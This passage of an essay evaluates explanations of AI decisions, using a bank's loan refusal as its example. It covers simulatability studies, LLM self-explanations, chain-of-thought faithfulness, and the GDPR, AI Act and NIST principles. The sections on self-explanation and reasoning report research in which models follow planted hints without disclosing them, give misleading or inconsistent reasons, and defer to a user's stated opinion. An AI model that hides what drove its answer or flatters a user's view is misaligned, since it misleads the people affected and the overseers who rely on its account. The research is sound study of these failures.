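The correction changed the ranking of explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense. With explanations from one AI model, an observer predicted 92% of that model's answers correctly, compared with 90% for explanations written by people. But the adjusted score was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. The observer in these tests was a language model, which made it possible to test thousands of cases.

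Leakage is a problem for the test, but Hase and colleagues don't regard it as a defect in an explanation. About 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked, and a good refusal letter also has to say that the bank refused the loan. The adjusted score reduces the credit for leaking but doesn't remove it, because letters that merely announced the decision would still raise the gain in the leaking group.

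Leakage also affects self-reports. When online workers rated the quality of explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. People may therefore rate a letter highly because it states the decision clearly, even if it barely explains the reasons.

### Does success at prediction carry over to real decisions?

A loan officer sees the model's output on her screen, so she has to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether results from artificial tasks, or *proxy tasks*, carry over to decisions like hers.

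In one study, people saw photographs of meals and two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI system. One kind showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the system had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the system would say that a meal exceeded a certain share of fat. In the real task, 102 people decided for themselves whether it did. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

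| | Predicting the system's answer | Making one's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the list of ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the system made a mistake, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the system made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Results from the proxy task did not suggest that showing people similar meals would help them catch mistakes. For example, when the system misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people could notice the mistake by comparing the pictures. Preference also did not predict performance in the real task, where most people preferred the list but caught fewer mistakes with it.

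Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. A person who has to predict the system must study the explanation, while a person who makes a decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up supports this view. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to attend to the explanations, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. But effort may not be the whole reason, because the two main tasks also differed in other ways. In the proxy task, participants saw how much fat the meal contained and didn't see the recommendation.

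A gain in accuracy on the real task is also limited evidence of understanding. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the system's recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The system was right about 75% of the time, so people with explanations could have done just as well by accepting every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, though again only with meals. Their findings are a good reason not to judge explanations for loan officers by prediction tests. They matter less for a debt adviser who tells clients whether the bank would approve them, because predicting the model is his job. The bank could test its officers by mixing files with known mistakes, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, into their normal work. It would also need files without mistakes, or an officer who objected to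 everything would get a perfect score.

### Predicting well and explaining badly

Baer and colleagues compared three of the five measures on the same people. Participants saw curves with a heat map and predicted whether a simulated AI system would put each curve in class A or class B. The system chose A if the decisive part of the curve had a peak and B if it had a valley. The rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the heat map to find the decisive part. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted 20 more without it, and then described the system's rule in their own words.

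| Overlap between the heat map and the decisive part | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% clearly made predictions worse, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Even perfect heat maps helped only some people, and many participants' accuracy stayed close to what they would get by guessing.

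With perfect maps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly. Only 12 of them described the rule correctly; nine described a wrong one and two said they had found no pattern. The prediction test would overstate understanding if the other 11 had learned to respond to a shape without being able to name it. But the rule may also have been hard to put into words, in which case the written answers understate what people understood. Interviews could help distinguish these possibilities.

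In the same study, people who rated the explanations higher tended to predict better when the heat maps were perfect, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. With worse maps, most of the correlations were close to zero. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, averaging 2.95 and 2.32 on a four-point scale. So self-ratings can be somewhat informative, but they seem least reliable when an explanation is inaccurate, which is when the bank most needs a warning.

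These recent results refine the findings of 2020 and 2021 without overturning them. Baer and colleagues used an invented rule instead of a real AI model. This let them control the accuracy of the heat maps, but it is unclear how far their results apply to loan decisions. Researchers also still measure different things. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and needed six categories to cover the measures used in them. *SimXAI* (2026), a study of chatbots that explain a model's outputs, counts correct answers and the number of exchanges people need for each one. These counts show how easily people can get an answer from the chatbot, but not what they could still work out afterwards without it.

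### Can a language model take the test instead?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have another AI model make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses such a model to estimate how useful different explanations would be to people. It relies on earlier work that found a positive correlation between such estimates and usefulness to people.

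Results from Hase and colleagues suggest caution about using a model as the observer in place of a person. Three of the researchers took the model's place for 600 cases. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the output agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation for whether an explanation helped was only 0.29. Sometimes an explanation confused the model but not the person, and sometimes the person could already predict the output without the explanation.

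*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people in these tests can predict a system's output without using the explanations. A model that has learned a lot about lending might predict the bank's decisions from the applicants' details and ignore the letters explaining them. Comparing its accuracy with and without the letters would reveal this, but wouldn't show how well the bank's customers can predict the decisions.

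## Can people understand an output from the model's own account of it?

Language models can write explanations of their own answers. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads each application and decides. It refuses our applicant, and when she asks why, it writes, "Your two missed payments suggest that you may have trouble repaying." This is easier for her to read than a table of contributions, and she can ask follow-up questions. But the explanation may not describe what led to the refusal.

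A language model produces text piece by piece. It uses all the text so far, including the application, to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces both the word "refuse" and the reason that follows in this way. The reason therefore comes from its own calculation, and no step puts the calculation behind "refuse" into words. The reason may still be accurate, because the same parameters process the same application both times. But the model has also learned from human writing which reasons banks usually give, so it could write a believable one whatever had caused the refusal.

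Suppose the applicant's sister has the same income and missed payments but has been in her job for four years, and a loan officer has typed "I would refuse this one" into her file. The model refuses her with the remark in her file but approves her without it. If the model's explanation is that she missed payments, she will probably believe it and never learn about the remark.

When a model writes its reason after the answer, the answer is already part of the text, and the model writes a reason that fits it. Many current models write out their reasoning first, as a *chain of thought*, and the answer then depends partly on that reasoning. However, the model still processes the whole file when it produces the answer, so the officer's remark can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

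### Prose about another method's numbers

A language model can also describe numbers that another method has calculated. The bank could keep its formula, use SHAP to calculate the contributions −2, −3 and −2, and have a language model put them into words. The text can be no more accurate than the numbers, and the language model can make mistakes in describing them.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that sends SHAP values and charts to ChatGPT. The package can also send descriptions of the inputs, the model's purpose and the kind of reader. The researchers tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions of the explanation on statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend", using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

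| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with ChatGPT's text, no added context | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with ChatGPT's text and added context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

In an earlier comparison by two of the same researchers, 27 doctors also preferred charts with generated text. Both studies collected ratings and opinions but didn't test whether anyone understood the model. The laypeople's confidence that they understood its reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but they might have been equally confident after reading a text with mistakes.

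ChatGPT sometimes made such mistakes during development, confusing the average prediction with the prediction for the patient. In the loan case, this would be like telling our applicant that she had scored 10, the average applicant's score, when she had scored 3. Dwiyanti and colleagues added instructions that define the symbols, but ratings can't show how well this worked. Their sample text also links one patient's high enzyme level to possible alcohol use. The model has no input for alcohol, so a patient could wrongly conclude that it had detected drinking.

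### Predicting the answers to related questions

If a model's explanation describes how the model decides, readers should be able to use it to predict the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this *counterfactual simulatability* in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

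They measured two properties of an explanation:

precision = correct predictions ÷ related questions whose answers the explanation implies

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

Suppose the bank's language model makes the same decisions as the old formula but gives our applicant this reason: "We refuse anyone with two or more missed payments." A reader uses it to predict six other decisions.

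| Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Prediction from the reason | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 3 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $20,000 | 2 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $30,000 | 4 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $80,000 | 2 | 1 | Refuse | Approve |
| $40,000 | 2 | 4 | Refuse | Approve |
| $40,000 | 0 | 1 | None | Approve |

The reason implies nothing about the last person, so that case doesn't count. The precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. A reason that covered only people with exactly our applicant's details could be 100% precise, but it would have very low generality.

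Chen and colleagues had people use GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. The predictions were 81% precise when the model had written its reasoning before the answer and 84% when it had explained itself afterwards. For the older GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%. They had expected reasoning before the answer to do better, but found no clear difference. When models had to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

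How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), although raters agreed moderately well about which explanations were convincing (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its answers easier to predict.

Unlike the gain in simulatability, precision isn't measured against predictions made without the explanation. In the loan table, someone who knew only that the model had refused our applicant and predicted "refuse" every time would also have got three of the five cases right.

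### Do self-explanations carry real information?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included the missing comparison. They tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks that resemble loan decisions. For example, a model read a short description of a patient, answered whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

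normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were 70% correct without explanations and 79% correct with them, the normalised gain would be 9 ÷ 30, or 30%, because accuracy could have risen by at most 30 percentage points. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points.

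Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that other models lack. But the advantage is small, because the other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the same gain. Most of the useful information was therefore available to any capable model that saw the case and the answer.

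Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, although a reader who trusted the stated principle would have expected it to continue again.

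Models seem to be worse at describing exactly what would change their answers. The bank's language model could tell our applicant that she would get a loan with an income of $500,000, which is probably true but hardly helps her. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between counterfactuals that change a model's answer and counterfactuals that alter the input only slightly. By default, models tended to offer large alterations that trivially changed the answer. Asking them to predict their own answers first didn't significantly improve the results.

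At least the bank can check a counterfactual by changing the application and running the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test. It also measures how small the change is and whether the change affects the parts of the text people consider relevant.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Experiments on chains of thought closely parallel the officer's remark in the sister's file. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

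| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do consistently better.

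The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Under a second method, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time but often presented the answer as if it were based on something else. Even a mention could help the sister, because she would learn that the remark was in her file.

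A reader might never see the reasoning, though. Young searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, but part of the gap may arise because the prompt told models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn of the hint. Some companies also don't show users the full reasoning, and a summary of it may omit something. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because developers could obtain only summaries of their reasoning.

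*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The paper tested this by having three models generate their reasoning many times. With 16 attempts, one model's rate of mentioning a professor's hint reached nearly 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. For two other kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

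The distinction is fair, since every explanation leaves things out. But it matters less to the sister, because she receives only one explanation. If it omits the only fact that changed the decision, she can't contest the remark, even if another attempt would have mentioned that fact.

### Training models to write reasoning that others can check

Companies train models' reasoning mainly to produce correct final answers, which doesn't necessarily make the reasoning easy to follow. Roytburg and colleagues gave weaker models the opening parts of stronger models' reasoning and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 stronger models, but its reasoning ranked 11th in usefulness to the weaker ones. More accurate models tended to rank lower in usefulness, though the tendency was moderate and had exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example,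 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first in usefulness.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reported a similar tension between how well a model solved school mathematics problems and how easily people could judge its solutions. It proposed easing the tension through training in which a weaker model learns to detect a stronger model's wrong solutions.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models directly on whether a reader could predict their answers. Their method for planted hints works as follows:

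1. The model answers a question with a hint and again without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the hint and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right.
4. Training makes successful reasoning more likely and unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

Before training, the reader detected 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer to a problem about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other cases.

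In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds the opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model wrote that this was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and it again answered no. Training made the reasoning more informative, but the opinion still determined the answer. A bank that trained its model this way would learn about the officer's remark more often, and would have to decide whether the remark should count.

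The method helped much less with ordinary related questions, improving predictions by only about 2 points. In some tests, even this gain came from more consistent answers rather than clearer reasoning. Training also helped little when a hint argued against an answer instead of for one. The reader was another language model, so these results don't show how much people would gain.

### What happens when people read the text?

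Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people as well as language models. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, before and then after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions at each stage, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

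Language models that made similar predictions gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models could decline to guess, which may explain some of this difference. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that people would benefit as much as the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study.

Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to a new question best when the explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to that question. They could be misled by a persuasive but irrelevant detail. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

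Fluent text therefore seems to make both real and false understanding easier. It can state a criterion in words that people without technical training can apply, but it also makes a wrong criterion easy to believe. Hong and Roth found that confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. This is especially risky because people already tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth). The only evidence from people is one small study of GPT-4, and explanations from newer models may help them more.

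The bank could test the model's stated reason before sending the letter. If the model gives the sister's missed payments as the reason, the bank can remove the officer's remark and run her application again, several times if the answers vary. Approvals would show that her missed payments alone had not been enough for a refusal.

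## What do laws and official standards require of an understandable explanation?

If the bank operates in the European Union, the law may require it to explain its refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

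Companies may still make such decisions under certain conditions, for instance if the person has explicitly consented. She can then give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 12, the company must provide this information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form and in clear and plain language, especially when addressing a child.

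The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful" or "intelligible". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it gave people a right to an explanation, because only the preamble mentions one, and a preamble can't create rights by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract.

### A contract for €10 a month

A phone operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. A scoring firm can owe people an explanation even when another company turns them down. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the other company relies heavily on it.

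D&B told CK a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. This suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that D&B hadn't told her enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. D&B sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done its duty.

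CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought D&B should disclose at least the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

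The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. A company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse it from explaining. CK has to be able to understand which of her data D&B used. For a credit profile like hers, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data.

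That last suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the Court left the decision to the Austrian judges and didn't say that counterfactuals are always sufficient.

The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean both "intelligible" and "valuable". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation would have to be both useful to the applicant and easy to understand.

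### Would the bank's letter be enough?

Suppose the bank refuses our applicant automatically. It could send her several kinds of explanation:

| What the bank sends | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a large network | No | It is neither concise nor intelligible |
| The loan formula on its own | Uncertain | It fits on one line, but she may never have seen a weighted sum |
| "We refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" | No | The bank didn't apply this rule |
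| "Your score was too low" | No | She can't tell which of her data the bank used |
| The three facts it used and the changes that would have led to approval | Probably | The Court suggested this kind of explanation |

The last letter might read: "We used your income of $40,000, your two missed payments and your one year in your current job. You would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, an income of $55,000 or four years in the job." The letter doesn't identify the payments the bank counted as missed. The applicant can find out by using her separate right to a copy of her data, and can then have the March payment corrected.

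The requirement to explain what the bank "actually" did is harder to meet if a language model makes the decision. If an officer's remark in her sister's file led the model to refuse the sister, a letter that mentioned only the missed payments would omit something the model used. An opinion about a person generally counts as personal data, so the sister would have good grounds for a complaint. But she would probably have to ask for a copy of her file to find out about the remark.

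The Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so applicants often won't be able to check for themselves whether an explanation is accurate. But they can complain to a data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the bank.

A bank may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Even the short letter above reveals something about the weights, because an extra $15,000, one fewer missed payment and three more years in the job are each enough to close the same gap. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that raises this objection must show the information to the authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at risk.

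The judgment sets no test of whether the applicant has understood. A judge would assess the letter itself. The bank doesn't have to test anyone's comprehension, but it could offer the results of such tests as evidence.

### Instructions, oversight and decisions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also protects people who work with AI systems. It distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a system or has someone develop it, from a *deployer*, which uses it. If the bank buys its loan model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's main duties to make systems understandable apply to high-risk systems, which include those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

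| Provision | Who must understand | What they must understand | Start date for credit assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer | How to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output correctly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but perhaps with little effect yet |

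Article 13 requires the software firm to give the bank instructions that are clear, correct and comprehensible. The instructions might state what a score of 3 means and which applicants the model is less accurate for. Under Article 14, the firm must also provide the system in a way that lets loan officers understand its limits, stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, and override it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

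In Speith and colleagues' terms, an overseer mainly needs to be able to recognise and assess outputs. Article 14 is meant to make possible what the officer does when she notices that a missed payment fell in the week of the transfer trouble, and she doesn't need to know how to design a better model to do it.

These articles require "proper", "correct" or "sufficient" understanding but include no way to measure it. A bank couldn't tell from Article 14 whether an officer who spots seven of ten planted errors understands the system well enough.

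Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the wording of those articles or of Article 86.

It did change Article 4, on "AI literacy", which has applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies originally had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI systems were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they only have to support the development of that literacy, and the new text adds that they needn't guarantee any specific level for any individual, which moves the EU further from setting a threshold.

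### A right that may have little to apply to

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply then.

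Suppose a loan officer reads the model's score, looks through the file and refuses the loan herself. The bank would have to explain what part the score played and what else the decision rested on. It is less clear whether it would also have to explain why the score was 3. One could argue that the missed payments behind the score are a main element of the decision, or that only the score is. The first reading seems better, because an applicant who learns only the score can't contest much.

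Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union didn't postpone that part of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Under the amended transition rules, if a high-risk system was in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Read literally, this excludes every loan model that banks use today, so a private bank could avoid Article 86 for years by not significantly changing its model's design. A court might read this more narrowly, because the rule seems mainly intended to spare providers from recertifying existing products.

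The bank's small formula may also fall outside the Act, which doesn't cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It therefore matters whether the weights came from training or from the bank's staff, a distinction the GDPR doesn't make.

### NIST's four principles

Standards bodies can describe a good explanation in more detail, though they can't give an applicant rights. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) gives such a description for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its principles are voluntary, and it doesn't claim that every AI system needs explanations.

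| Principle | What it asks for | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons | The bank's letter gives a reason, good or bad |
| Meaningful | The intended recipient understands the explanation | The applicant understands the letter |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output | The letter names the missed payments, which the model counted |
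| Knowledge limits | The system works only within its intended conditions and when it is confident enough | The model passes people with no credit history to a loan officer |

NIST's first principle sets no standard of quality, so a printout of a million weights would count as an explanation, as it does for Erasmus and colleagues. The printout could be accurate, but it wouldn't be meaningful to the applicant. A letter that attributed the decision to her other debts could be meaningful in NIST's sense, because she would understand it, but it would be inaccurate. Meaningfulness and accuracy therefore need separate tests, as plausibility and faithfulness do.

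Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. If a model counted two missed payments, "The model counted two missed payments" is an accurate explanation even if the applicant missed only one.

Phillips and colleagues expect the two principles to conflict at times, because a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard to use. For example, a neuroscience professor tells a colleague more about a new finding than she tells her parents. The official American alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" also omits the reasons for the warning so that many people can understand it and act quickly. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow flexible measures of accuracy.

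This flexibility covers both explanations that leave things out and explanations that are partly false. The tornado alert is incomplete but true, like a letter stating only that missed payments lowered the applicant's score the most. The rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" is short because it is false in some cases. Readers of the four principles can't tell how much falsehood, as opposed to brevity, is acceptable.

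Phillips and colleagues review ways to measure both qualities, including prediction tests and ratings for the first. They set no pass mark for any of these measures and argue that measurement has to adapt to different audiences. They found little work on measuring knowledge limits.

It also compares people against the same principles and finds that they often fall short. Research on juries found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists were misleading or likely to confuse jurors. In other experiments, people gave reasons for choices they had never made. A loan officer who refuses an applicant on instinct might also give a reason that had little to do with her decision. This doesn't excuse a bad explanation from an AI system, but anyone who sets a strict threshold for machines should check whether the people those machines replace would meet it.

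The 2021 report is partly out of date, since it identified no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its outputs, and chatbots now do. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 and also voluntary, refers readers to the four principles. It links explainability to how a system made a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the output means to the user. For our applicant, explainability would cover the sum that produced her score, and interpretability would include the fact that a score of 3 is too low for a loan.

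### What the international standards define

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define explainability in their 2022 AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand". The standard adds that an explanation is meant to answer the question "why?", not to show that the system did the best thing. By this definition, the bank can explain why the model counts a short time in a job against the applicant without defending that choice.

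The definition doesn't specify which humans have to understand. A statement of the weights might satisfy it if the bank's analysts could follow them, even if no applicant could. ISO/IEC (2025) published a newer document on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. It is organised around the aims of different groups, including researchers, companies and policymakers, and describes methods for achieving them. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or experts aren't ready to agree on a full standard.

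Following TS 6254 does not show that a bank or software firm complies with the AI Act. For that, the Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, such as the duty to give deployers clear instructions. Delays to these standards helped to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

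## Is understandability a usable standard for judging explanation methods?

A bank that wants to explain its loan refusals can choose among formulas, attributions, counterfactuals and simplified rules. A usable standard has to rank these options, and different judges who apply it to the same explanation should reach the same verdict. A bank shouldn't be able to raise its score without improving the explanation, and a high score should mean that the explanation serves its purpose. Brevity would meet the first two requirements, since anyone can count words and rank the shortest letter first. It would fail the other two, because a letter that said only "No" would rank first without explaining the refusal.

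### The case for understandability

Explanations are for people, so it seems natural to judge them by whether people understand. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that the main goal of explanations is to make a model understandable to the people concerned. They also write that it is still unclear how researchers should evaluate XAI methods.

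If understanding consists of abilities, or at least shows in them, researchers can test it. Speith and colleagues found published tests for four of their six abilities. One study tested assessing by having people choose among models that were equally accurate but used different strategies. Another tested intervening by having people work out which values would have to change to alter a decision tree's output. Researchers could in principle test designing by asking people to rebuild a network and set its weights by hand.

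Such tests also help judges agree, because a prediction about a loan is right or wrong whoever marks it. Explanations in people's own words are harder to mark, but judges can still mostly agree on them. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, two people independently sorted 200 descriptions of the system's rule into correct, incorrect and none. They agreed on 173 and settled the other 27 by discussion.

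### Why not aim directly at fairness or safety?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks the field is pursuing the wrong goal. According to Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), a summary of her paper, one of her two main objections is that it is unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the model's inner workings or the justification for the prediction. An account of how signals passed through a network doesn't justify its output, just as people who give reasons for an answer don't describe how their neurons fired.

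Her other complaint is that people want understanding for the sake of something else, such as fairness, and that there may be better ways to achieve that goal. A regulator who worries about discrimination wouldn't need to understand the model to compare how often the bank refuses women and men with similar records.

The first complaint is much weaker once we specify which aspect of the system a person should understand and which ability would show that they do. Speith and colleagues reply to the second that the same few abilities serve many different aims, so it makes sense to study them in their own right. They also distinguish between whether a system is fair and whether a person can tell that it is. Refusal rates might show that the bank treats women and men alike, but our applicant couldn't learn from them that the bank had wrongly recorded her March payment as missed. She can find that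 error only if she is able to assess her own refusal.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that we need explanations when we can't fully state what we want from a system. We don't need them from machines that sort letters by postal code, because we know what counts as success and have tested the machines thoroughly. But no one can list in advance every way a bank's loan model might discriminate. If the bank can state a goal precisely enough to measure, it should measure it directly, as Krishnan recommends. Explanations are more useful for noticing problems that nobody thought to measure.

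Her objection also means that a good score applies to the letter and not to the model, because a letter can be perfectly clear about an unfair model.

### Different audiences, different verdicts

Understandability depends on the audience, so no single judgment of a letter holds for every reader. Two judges can still agree if they name the same audience and task, but a result for applicants can't be assumed to hold for auditors.

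An average can also hide differences between people within one audience, as it did for the perfect heat maps in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. A bank would learn more from the share of applicants who reach a required level, such as five correct answers out of six.

### When the explainer has something to hide

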